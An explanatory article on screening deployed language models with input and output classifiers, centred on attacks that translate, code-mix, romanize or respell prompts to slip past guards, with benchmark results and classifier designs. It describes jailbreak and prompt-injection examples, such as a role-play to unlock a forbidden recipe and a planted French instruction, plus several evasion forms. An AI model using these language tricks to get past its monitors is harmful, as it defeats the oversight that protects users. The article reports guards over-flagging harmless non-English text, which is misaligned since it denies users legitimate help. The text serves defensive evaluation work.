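# Screening the inputs and outputs of deployed language models for attacks that cross or mix languages

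## What a screen does and how language changes the task

A language model that a company offers to the public, such as the assistant in a bank's app, usually has a screen, which is one or more separate models that check its inputs and outputs. An input classifier scores a prompt or other incoming text before the assistant acts on it. An output classifier scores the assistant's answer, either after or while the assistant generates it. Some classifiers are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to generate a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Because the screen is separate from the assistant, an operator can change it without retraining the assistant.

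Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) observe in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, a report on a small guard model for Russian and English, that published guards have been trained and evaluated mainly on English. An attack that such a classifier catches in English may therefore pass when translated, spelled in another script or spread over two languages.

### The path of one request

Suppose a hotel guest writes in Portuguese to ask whether she can move her booking by a day. The input classifier scores her message. If it raises no flag, the system retrieves the hotel's conditions, in English, and an email from the travel agency that made the booking, in German. Both go into the same context as the guest's question, so whoever wrote the email can get text to the assistant without logging in. The assistant drafts an answer in Portuguese, the output classifier scores the draft, and the guest reads it.

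Three languages have gone through the system by then, and a classifier can catch attacks only in the text it receives. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for the chip maker's guardrail software, lists separate checks for retrieved documents and for tool calls (the step where the assistant would change the booking), but notes that checks on input and output are the most common. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, a cloud service, has one detector for what the user types and another for documents and emails from third parties. Oblakov and colleagues say that an instruction in a retrieved document that their guard never sees is out of its scope. Anyone judging a screen should ask early which of these texts it receives and in which languages.

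### What can follow a flag

A flag has no effect until the surrounding application acts on it. Oblakov and colleagues treat it as a triage signal, and the application responds by blocking, refusing or rewriting. An input check in NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* can reject the text and stop any further processing, or it can alter the text, for instance by masking personal details, and let the altered version through.

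According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer whose request to a Claude model triggers a classifier receives a normal response labeled "refusal". In most cases the response also includes a policy area, such as cyber or biological harm. The refusal can arrive before the model has produced anything or partway through an answer. If it arrives partway through, Anthropic tells the developer to discard the incomplete answer.

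Other operators, and Anthropic itself, send flagged requests elsewhere. When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the less capable Opus 5 handles it instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting suspicious cyber traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. Microsoft suggests asking the user to reword the prompt or handing a customer over to a human agent. Human review can also happen afterwards, as in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which describes trained staff assessing a flagged conversation or account in context. Such review is of little use for Amharic text if none of the reviewers read Amharic.

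Finally, the operator can log the flag and wait for a pattern before acting. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level first gets an error and a warning email. If such requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access.

What a screen does with the questions it flags affects how many mistakes are acceptable. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that flagged almost all biology questions, including ones that were almost certainly harmless. It accepted the annoyance to users because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic, and because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Flagged users still got an answer from a less capable model, and an outright block with the same error rate would have been considerably worse for them. In August 2026 Anthropic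 retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer of these biology fallbacks.

### Three things a classifier may be looking for

The word "unsafe" covers at least three different things a screen might look for, which are often confused. The model card for Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, a small open classifier, divides "prompt attacks" into prompt injections and jailbreaks. A prompt injection plants instructions in user or third-party text so that the model does something its developer or user did not intend. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around the safety behaviour trained into the model. The third target, a harmful request made plainly, falls outside both categories.

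People disagree about how to distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, complained in March 2024 that people use the term when they mean jailbreaking (Willison (2024)). By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application to join untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. SC Media reports that the security organisation OWASP counts jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) criticise existing detectors for merging the two and for often mistaking merely toxic text for a jailbreak.

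A harmless stand-in makes the difference easier to see. Imagine that peanut recipes were dangerous and that developers had trained the assistant to refuse them. One classifier looks for attempts to override instructions, another for forbidden content. Both are working correctly if they give these verdicts:

| Text | Override classifier | Content classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I make tomato soup?" | pass | pass |
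| "How do I make peanut soup?" (plain forbidden request) | pass | flag |
| A request to play a cook whom no rules bind, and to give the peanut soup recipe (jailbreak) | flag | flag |
| An email for checking, with a line telling the assistant to drop the task and tell a pirate joke (prompt injection) | flag | pass |

The pirate joke comes from pnote.eu's *The distractible LLM*, where the planted line is a French instruction to tell the joke in English. The instruction contains nothing harmful for a content classifier to flag.

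Llama Prompt Guard 2 is an override classifier in this sense. Meta designed it to flag explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful", so it will pass a plainly worded dangerous request by design. Its scope is narrow even within prompt injection. One of Microsoft's examples of a document attack is a planted command to post an announcement on the company's blog, and that command doesn't mention earlier instructions. The previous version of Prompt Guard had a label meant for such text, but Meta removed it because it had found the objective too broad to be useful.

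Datta and Rajasekar's tests show how much the difference can matter. They ran the classifier on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in otherwise ordinary content. It flagged none of the 58 harmless texts, but it missed 66 of the 67 malicious ones (98.5%). The narrow scope probably explains much of this. However, ProtectAI's detector, built specifically for prompt injection, missed 97% of the same malicious texts, so the benchmark itself may be hard.

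Two careful annotators would also disagree about some texts. Datta and Rajasekar found a prompt in a public test set that asks for a linguist's views on translating a historical novel and ends by telling the model to let this prompt override all previous requests. The test set labels it a jailbreak, which Datta and Rajasekar call an error because the purpose is academic. Under Meta's definition, a screen would be right to flag it. A recall figure for "attacks" means little unless the reader knows which definition the test set follows.

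### Recall, false positives, threshold and AUC

Most classifiers give each text a score, and the operator picks a threshold: the score at or above which the system flags the text. In the simplest arrangement, which *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes, the system blocks whatever exceeds the threshold and forwards the rest to the assistant. Recall is the share of real attacks or harmful texts that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Take an invented test of 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks and 900 are harmless, with scores between 0 and 1:

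| Threshold | Flags among 100 attacks | Flags among 900 harmless prompts | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97 | 180 | 97% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 27 | 90% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 9 | 70% | 1% |

The three rows describe the same classifier. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless texts, so neither recall nor the false positive rate (FPR) is very informative without the other. In the BIPIA test, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard had a recall of 100%, but its FPR was also 100% because it flagged every text in the set.

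The area under the curve (AUC) summarises all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. For the invented test, plotting recall against FPR and joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 0.97. The test has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless text, and the harmful text would score higher in roughly 87,000 of them.

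Even with an AUC as high as 0.97, an operator who can tolerate only one false flag in a hundred harmless prompts would miss 30 of the 100 attacks. Some developers therefore also report recall at 1% FPR, which is 70% in the table. The two measures can differ by much more. On Meta's private English benchmark, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 but a recall at 1% FPR of only 21.2%.

A guard model that answers with a single word still has a threshold, even if nobody chose it. Oblakov and colleagues compare the model's internal scores for "safe" and "unsafe" and take the larger, which amounts to a fixed threshold of 0.5. They did not calibrate this threshold separately for Russian and English.

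### The forms of cross-language manipulation

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* includes a "Multilingual/Obfuscated Attack" among its attack scenarios. The language part of such an attack has one of five basic structures. Each is shown below with an innocent question about a museum's opening hours and an example of someone who might write that way for ordinary reasons.

| Form | Harmless example | Ordinary writer |
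|---|---|---|
| Wholly translated prompt | "À quelle heure le musée ouvre-t-il le dimanche ?" | Any French speaker |
| Words swapped between languages | "What time does the musée open on Sonntag?" | A bilingual person chatting as they do at home |
| Instruction among passages in another language | A German newsletter from the museum with an English question in the middle | Someone who has pasted in a text they cannot read |
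| Romanization (Latin letters for a language that usually has another script) | "Sangrahalay ravivaar ko kitne baje khulta hai?" | A Hindi speaker with an English keyboard |
| Request for an answer in another language | "What time does the museum open on Sunday? Answer in Turkish." | A host writing for a Turkish visitor |

A mixed-language prompt either swaps languages word by word, which linguists call code-switching or code-mixing, or places whole passages in different languages side by side. The forms also combine, as in the French email that asked for its joke in English. In the last row, unlike the others, the output classifier has the harder task because it must judge Turkish, while the input classifier receives an English prompt that it can read easily.

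Attacks that change language often change spelling too. According to Oblakov and colleagues, attacks in Russian may instruct the assistant to replace its rules and also use transliteration, inserted symbols or letters typed in the wrong keyboard layout.

### Two models with unequal knowledge of a language

All these forms exploit the possibility that the assistant handles a language better than its classifier does. Suppose somebody translates an attack into Swahili. If both models handle Swahili well, the classifier flags the attack. If both handle it poorly, the attack gets past the classifier but achieves little, because the assistant cannot process it properly. The danger is in languages that the assistant handles well and the classifier handles badly. Such languages are likely to exist, because classifiers run on every request and so have to be fast and inexpensive to run. Anthropic describes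 its own classifiers as smaller AI systems, and the guard of Oblakov and colleagues, which has 0.6 billion parameters, has not been validated outside Russian and English.

Vendors' language lists give a rough idea of the gap. Meta evaluated Llama Prompt Guard 2 in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Microsoft trained and tested Prompt Shields on Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, and warns that other languages may work "with varying quality". The two lists cover ten languages in total, and neither includes Arabic, Russian, Indonesian or Swahili. A classifier may still work in an unlisted language, but only testing it in that language can show whether it does. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) argues that jailbreak detectors must adapt to many languages to be robust.

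A screen that tries to close the gap by treating foreign or mixed text as suspicious in itself will mostly flag people who live in several languages. They write in all of these forms daily, as the right-hand column of the museum table illustrates. Something similar already happens with spelling. At its fixed threshold, the guard of Oblakov and colleagues flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests in clean text, but 26.2% of harmless requests converted to the wrong keyboard layout, which is what a Russian speaker produces by forgetting to switch the keyboard.

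## Measuring a classifier language by language

An English test score is weak evidence about how a classifier behaves in Swahili. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of guard models scored highest in English, and it calls English-centred evaluation "a deceptive ceiling". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open guard model, explains that an English test never exercises the classifier's decision boundary in other languages. An operator therefore needs the recall and false positive rate for each language its users write in, and can compare those figures only if the tests differ in little besides language.

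### Building the test set

The usual method is to write one list of items and translate it into every language. Otherwise, lower recall in Thai than in English might only mean that the Thai prompts were harder. Every language also needs harmless items to measure the false positive rate, since recall means little without it. Some of these items should sound alarming, like a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. In *Exstill* (2026), a developers' report that compares several guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The developers' own guard flagged 9.8%. A test with only ordinary questions, such as ones about opening hours, would probably have missed most of these errors.

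A developer should put every translation and paraphrase of an item in the same data split as the original, whether that is training, tuning or testing. If the developer trains a classifier on the French version of a prompt and tests it on the Turkish version, the Turkish score will be too high because the classifier was trained on the same content.

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) describe a workable translation procedure in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. They used Google's system to translate English prompts into seven Southeast Asian languages, then had people fluent in English and the target language edit the results. They started from machine output because translators working from scratch produced different versions of the same sentence. The editors could also make the wording ruder to bring it closer to what people really type.

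Testing a classifier on translated prompts without a human check of the translations is risky. MultiJail, a common test set, consists of 315 English prompts translated into nine languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, had native speakers rate its 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The raters found 40 of them poor or unintelligible and noted problems in another 66. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". If a classifier correctly allows that prompt, the test counts it as a miss.

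Text that a model generates directly in the target language needs the same check. For *SEA-Guard* (2026), 32 native speakers reviewed synthetic prompts and responses in Southeast Asian languages and judged 8.24% of them poor in both writing and label. That rate may be tolerable in training data, but in a test set it could hide a five-point difference between two languages.

Language models are a doubtful substitute for these reviewers. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), a study of Bashkir, compared model judges with native speakers on 100 texts. The rank correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) was 0.46 for grammar and 0.16 for correctness of the language, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

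Even a correct translation can be a poor test item. In a joint exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI safety institutes tested two assistants in ten languages. Native speakers had validated the translations, but the institutes concluded that literal translation is insufficient. For example, English personal names left in the translated prompts accidentally made them mixed-language.

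Translated prompts also cover only what the English writers thought of. Tasawong and colleagues therefore asked native speakers to write safe and unsafe prompts on 1,338 local topics, each in their own language and in English. The paired versions allow comparison between languages on local content. However, annotators disagreed more about cultural content, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family, than about general topics. Items without a clear majority were labelled "sensitive", which counted as safe for prompts and harmful for responses. A tester should report these items separately, since counting them as either safe or harmful shifts the recall or the FPR.

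Old labels are also worth rechecking. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate MultiJail's 315 supposedly harmful prompts, and it rated 45 of them as benign or mostly harmless. Native speakers had noticed one prompt that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

Overlap with training data can inflate every score in the test. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, checked their own benchmark in three steps:

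1. They looked for identical texts in the training and test sets.
2. They repeated the search after evening out differences in character encoding, capitals and spacing and removing invisible characters.
3. They used sentence embeddings to find the most similar training query under the same safety rule for each test query, and read every pair with a similarity of at least 0.70.

The first two steps found no matches. The third produced 14 pairs, but no pair contained two substantively identical requests. For a translated benchmark, the embedding search has to run across languages, because text matching can't connect a Korean prompt with its English original. Many public sets have English originals. According to *Exstill*, PolyGuardPrompts is a translation of the English WildGuardTest, and NVIDIA's Nemotron test set is an adaptation of the English Aegis 2.0 test. Tuning a guard model on the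 English original also exposes it to the content of the translation.

Another control, easy to run but rarely used, is a placebo that changes only some spaces in the English text. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) included one. One guard, TS-Guard, changed 4.5% of its verdicts on the placebo and 9.3% when the request was in Turkish, so only about 4.8 points, or about half the change seen with Turkish, are attributable to the translation.

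### How many prompts each language needs

The FPR usually determines the size of the test, because operators want it to be very low. Suppose an operator wants to show that a classifier's FPR in Turkish is below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the probability that 299 independent harmless prompts would all pass is 0.99^299, or about 0.05. An operator who tests about 300 harmless Turkish prompts and sees no false alarms can therefore state with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1%. With only 100 prompts and no false alarms, the operator can state with the same confidence only that it is below 3%.

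One false alarm raises the requirement to 473 prompts, and two raise it to 628. A good classifier can easily fail the 299-prompt test by chance. One with a true FPR of 0.5% passes without a false alarm only about 22% of the time (0.995^299). With 2,000 prompts, the operator can accept up to 12 false alarms and still make the claim, and the same classifier passes about 80% of the time.

The prompts must be independent, and 300 variations on ten templates are not. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's 1,220 test cases come from only 58 user requests. When one of these, a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris, was in Turkish, the share of its steps that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. This request accounts for 26 test cases, but they are much closer to one observation than to 26. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow for this reason.

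Testing more languages raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If the true FPR were 1% in each of ten languages, the chance of at least one passing the 299-prompt test would be about 40%. An operator who wants 95% confidence in all ten claims together needs roughly 530 prompts per language, again with no false alarms.

Measuring recall on the same prompts in every language saves a good deal of work, because fewer prompts are needed to detect a difference. Suppose a classifier catches 270 of 300 harmful prompts in English and 255 of 300 in Swahili. If the two sets of prompts are unrelated, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 5.3 points and could be due to chance. If the prompts are the same in both languages, and the classifier catches 20 of them only in English and 5 only in Swahili, the margin falls to about 3.2 points and the difference is very likely real.

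Public tests are small by these standards. The general part of SEA-SafeguardBench has 600 prompts per language, split evenly between harmful and harmless. The roughly 300 harmless prompts are just enough to support a claim that the false-positive rate is below 1%, provided the classifier flags none of them.

### The 2024 benchmark

Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, presented their work as the first systematic study of guard models across languages. They assembled seven test sets. Where a set existed only in English, they used Google Translate to produce versions in Chinese, German, Russian, Arabic, Korean, Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. They then ran four open guard models and reported F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are really harmful. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision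 + recall), here multiplied by 100. On the Aegis test set the scores were:

| Guard model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 85.0 | 79.0 |
| MD-Judge | 84.6 | 35.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.8 | 63.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

MD-Judge nearly matched the best guard in English but was by far the worst in the other languages, so an operator who looked only at English scores could easily have picked it. Scores were also lower in languages with less web text. On another dataset, ToxicChat, Aegis-Defensive's F1 was 63.8 in English, 53.7 in the high-resource group, 45 in the medium-resource group and 23.1 for Bengali and Swahili.

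On a third set, XSafety, Aegis-Defensive scored higher outside English (73.1) than in English (67.6). Yang and colleagues had found that this guard flags harmless text in low-resource languages unusually often, but XSafety doesn't penalise such errors because it contains only harmful prompts. Precision is therefore always 100%, and F1 depends on recall alone.

The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. The guards it tested are old, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked the machine translations. It still showed that the gap existed and that its size varied greatly between guards.

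### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The variation between guards has persisted. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a report on a guardrail platform, gives F1 scores on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that native speakers translated and adapted:

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard-8B | 95.4 | 77.4 | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 |
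| Qwen3Guard-4B (strict setting) | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 75.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 74.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 50.7 |

The two best guards in English are nearly useless in Arabic. Llama Guard 3 has almost no gap between languages, but only because it scores low in all of them, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a guard works well.

Such tables can't replace an operator's own test. On RTP-LX, Zhao and colleagues report an F1 of 96 for PolyGuard-Qwen and 78 for the 4B Qwen3Guard, while *OpenGuardrails* reports averages of 80.9 and 85.0, respectively. An operator's choice between these guards would therefore depend on which table they read. The two comparisons may have used different languages, settings or ways of turning the benchmark's ratings into labels.

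Tasawong and colleagues found a smaller and more even loss across 20 guard and general-purpose models. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUC, covers all thresholds. On the general prompts, scores averaged 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, with Tamil and Burmese the hardest. Llama Guard 4 lost 8.0 points and Llama Guard 3 lost 3.5, so the newer version was less robust in this case.

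A much larger failure appears on BabelSafe, a set of queries that a language model wrote directly in 13 language settings, based on rules in regional AI regulations. The 8B Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 85 on the older PolyGuardPrompts set, but it caught 4% of BabelSafe's harder queries, which hide a violation in professional or bureaucratic language. Language probably doesn't explain most of this failure, because the 4% figure includes English queries and many of the rules cover matters that general guards don't look for, such as concealing that content is AI-generated. The gpt-oss-safeguard model, which received the relevant rule along with each query, caught 72%.

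The cleanest isolation of language comes from Demirkiran and Ernstberger. They tested 19 guards that check an assistant's tool calls before it makes them. They translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left the rest of the record in English. The changes are in percentage points:

| Guard | Recall, German | Recall, Amharic | FPR, German | FPR, Amharic |
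|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −3.1 | −7.4 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 0.0 | +1.7 | +4.7 | +5.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters lost a significant amount of recall in any language, but several with 12 billion or more blocked more harmless steps. Measuring recall alone would therefore have missed this problem in the mid-sized guards, which would have wrongly blocked more actions for non-English users.

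Gemini's verdicts were perfectly stable because the rest of the record contained enough information to reach them without the user's request. When the researchers removed the request, the verdicts did not change. A classifier that reads only the prompt doesn't have this other information, so Gemini's result should not reassure anyone choosing such a classifier.

### The Stanford study of refusals

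In a Stanford study published in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the reasons why safety varies with language. They measured the assistants' own refusals and tested no separate classifier, although the study's title refers to guardrails. They sent MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, ten times each, and collected about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded each response, and the researchers reduced the grades to safe or unsafe.

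They then applied item response theory, a method from educational testing. It models a pupil's chance of solving a problem from the pupil's ability minus the problem's difficulty. Here the pupil is an assistant and solving the problem means responding safely:

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

| Symbol | Varies with | Meaning |
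|---|---|---|
| θ | assistant | its general tendency to respond safely |
| δ | assistant and language | its extra strength or weakness in this language |
| β | prompt | how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | language | how much harder this language is overall |
| τ | prompt and language | the difficulty left over for this prompt in this language |
| α | prompt | how sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe assistants |

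In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. In an invented example, an assistant has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 0.5 and α = 1, so the probability of a safe response in English is σ(1.5), or 82%. If Thai adds γ = 0.2 and this prompt adds τ = 0.8 in Thai, the probability falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. A plain failure rate would show the drop, but the model attributes most of it to that one prompt and little to Thai in general.

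Contrary to what earlier work would predict, 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand Bengali does not explain the difference. An audit found incomprehension in 2.2% of the Grok responses, and correcting for it changed the failure rates by less than one point. The count of 22 overstates the breadth of the evidence because the 61 configurations are 16 base models run at different sampling settings. The 22 are all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Six of the 16 base models were least safe in English.

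Average translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. Bad translations mattered mainly among the largest gaps. Six of the 50 largest involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance.

These results don't show whether a separate classifier is more accurate in Swahili or in English, because an assistant's refusals can depend on training that a classifier doesn't share. MultiJail is also meant to contain only harmful prompts, so an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score, and the study yields no FPR. But an operator can't assume that the assistant behind the screen is safest in English, so recall in English deserves as much attention as recall in other languages. The errors in MultiJail also affect the guard comparisons that use it. The same model would work on classifier verdicts, with "flagged" in place of "safe" for harmful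 items, to find prompts that fail in only one language.

### Why accuracy falls outside English

The best-supported cause of a classifier's weak performance in a language is a lack of training data in that language. *CultureGuard* (2025) compares two guards built on the same model. The one trained on English safety data averaged 64.2, and the one trained on multilingual data averaged 81.7. The English-only guard still did better than chance, so some of what it had learned carried over to other languages. In *CREST* (2025), scores on low-resource languages absent from training were close to scores on those included. A developer may therefore not need examples in every language if training covers enough related ones.

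A second possible cause is how a language model splits text into fragments, called tokens, before reading it. A model whose vocabulary comes mostly from English may split an Amharic word into many short pieces that each carry little meaning. This explanation is plausible, but none of the comparisons above tests it separately. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests, verdicts changed more often as languages became rarer, from 1.5 points above the placebo for French to 4.4 for Amharic, averaged over the nine guards below 13 billion parameters. Amharic was also the only language in a non-Latin script, and the researchers say they can't separate the effect of script from that of scarcity. The placebo results show that guards can react to tiny differences in how text is split into tokens, but not that splitting words into more pieces causes misses.

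Poorly aligned representations are a related possible cause. Inside a multilingual model, a sentence and its translation should produce similar patterns of numbers, so that a boundary learned in English also works in Thai. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Peng and Søgaard that found physical concepts align less well across languages than abstract ones. In Zhang's results, the largest values of τ are concentrated in physical categories such as theft and weapons, while discrimination has lower values. This is consistent with the 2024 finding, but the values come from refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

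Guards may also learn to treat a foreign language or script as a warning sign. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes multilingual training data designed to remove a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises the "unsafe" score. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found something similar in several of the guards that over-block. These guards changed their verdicts most often when nothing else in the record repeated the user's request in English. Such a shortcut would explain why the FPR can rise in a language while recall holds steady.

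If test items are mistranslated, a classifier's apparent loss in a language may come from the test rather than the classifier. *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (2026) describes one way to check. The researchers took a set of English queries that a judge model had blocked every time, translated the foreign versions back into English, and had the model judge them again. If the model had missed the foreign versions because it read the language poorly, its block rate should recover. Their results fit the other explanation, that the original translation had weakened the queries' intent, although they call the test inconclusive. Back-translation can also lose meaning, so having a native speaker read the missed items is a better check.

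Cultural content is the hardest cause to isolate. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to a US institution, and in five of those the prompt seemed less threatening or different in tone in their culture. In SEA-SafeguardBench the average loss from English was 6.1 points on prompts about local topics and 5.7 on general ones, so local subject matter barely widened the gap. The classifiers did much worse on requests for culturally harmful content, even in English. Llama Guard 3 scored 56.7 in English and 47.4 in the local languages on these requests, against 93.9 and 90.4 on general prompts. Disputed labels and a different share of harmful items may explain part of that drop, since both affect this measure. But translating a prompt for the classifier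 is unlikely to help when the classifier also fails on the English version.

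## Classifiers that read the prompt in its original language

The most direct way to screen a Turkish prompt is to give it, untranslated, to a classifier that handles Turkish. These classifiers range from encoders with 22 million parameters to guard models with 8 billion. Another design uses the assistant's internal activations instead of a language model of its own.

### Small encoders

An encoder is a language model that reads text but writes none. Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M, the override classifier from Meta, is a typical case. An encoder of this kind gets from text to score in four steps:

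1. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens.
2. The encoder turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts these layer by layer, taking all the other tokens into account.
3. A small final layer reduces the result to two raw numbers, called logits, one for "benign" and one for "malicious".
4. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "malicious" is the score.

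If a question about museum hours gets a logit of 3 for "benign" and −1 for "malicious", the score is e^−1 / (e^−1 + e^3), or about 0.02.

An encoder learns a language mostly during pretraining, before it is trained to detect attacks. Meta built the 86M model on mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder from Microsoft, and then trained it on attacks in English and other languages. The 22M model uses DeBERTa-xsmall, which has no multilingual version. The two models perform similarly in English, but on Meta's multilingual test the AUC is 0.995 for the larger model and 0.942 for the smaller. This means that when an attack is paired with a harmless text, the smaller model rates the harmless text as the more likely attack in about 6 pairs out of 100, compared with 1 in 200 for the larger. The 22M model is cheaper to run but a poor choice for an operator with many users who write in languages other than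 English.

Meta also changed the tokenizer. An attacker can insert spaces into a word to break it into fragments that the classifier doesn't associate with attacks. The new tokenizer resists this. The model card does not show how the change affects Thai, which people write without spaces between words.

Another change concerns overconfidence about harmless text. Ordinary training keeps rewarding the model for raising the "benign" logit on harmless examples that it already classifies correctly. Meta added a penalty based on energy, which the research it cites defines as follows for a classifier with two logits, b and m:

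E = −log(e^b + e^m)

Suppose one harmless prompt gets logits of 12 and 1, and another gets 4 and −1. The energies are about −12 and −4, and the probabilities of "benign" are 99.998% and 99.3%. Both classifications are correct, but a penalty on large negative energy falls mainly on the first. According to Meta, the penalty keeps the model from overfitting to the harmless texts in its training data and makes it more precise on unfamiliar text. Meta credits it with the large gain in recall at 1% FPR over the first Prompt Guard. The penalty may also help with harmless text in languages with little training data, since that text is unfamiliar too, but Meta reports recall at 1% FPR only for English.

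The classifier reads at most 512 tokens at a time. Meta tells developers to split longer inputs into segments and scan them in parallel. If the system flags a document whenever it flags any segment, longer documents are more likely to cause false alarms. With a false positive rate of 1% per segment and independent errors, a harmless document of 20 segments has an 18% chance of being flagged. A language that the tokenizer splits into more tokens needs more segments for the same content, so its users would see more false alarms.

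A small encoder is the better choice when an operator wants a check that uses little compute on every message and retrieved document, and two labels are enough. Meta recommends fine-tuning the model on prompts from the application, since attacks and harmless inputs differ between applications. However, an encoder outputs a score without an explanation and must be retrained to cover a new category.

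### Generative guard models

A generative guard model writes its verdict as text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such family, Qwen3Guard-Gen, with models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For every check, the model receives a long instruction containing the task, the safety policy, the conversation and the required output format. It outputs a severity label (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm. One category, used only for inputs, covers explicit attempts to override the assistant's instructions, so the same model screens for both forbidden content and jailbreaks.

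An operator who needs an adjustable threshold can recover a score from the verdict. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts these into probabilities. At the position of the verdict, a guard with two labels should give almost all the probability to "safe" and "unsafe". Dividing one by their sum gives

score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe)) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe)

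where z is the logit and σ again converts a number into a probability. If "unsafe" has a logit two points below "safe", the score is 0.12. The guard writes "safe", but a system with a threshold of 0.1 flags the prompt. Some tokenizers split "unsafe" into two pieces, in which case the developer compares the first tokens at which the verdicts differ.

With three labels, the most likely one can have less than half the probability. For example, Qwen3Guard-Gen might assign a prompt 40% safe, 35% controversial and 25% unsafe. If it outputs the most likely label, the verdict is "safe", although the other two labels total 60%. An operator who wants a cautious score can add the probabilities of "controversial" and "unsafe", while one who is more worried about false alarms can use "unsafe" alone. Either score requires the software that runs the guard to expose token probabilities. Open models such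 as this one allow that, but a hosted service may return only the label.

Because people rarely mark a text as controversial, the Qwen Team had to create that label. It split the training data in half and trained a strict and a loose version of the guard on each half, using different mixes of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked a text "controversial" when the two versions disagreed. An operator can treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

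The choice of mode matters much more outside English. These are the 8B model's F1 scores on the toxic prompts of RTP-LX:

| Mode | English | Korean | Arabic | Average of 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 92.1 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Loose | 74.8 | 54.9 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

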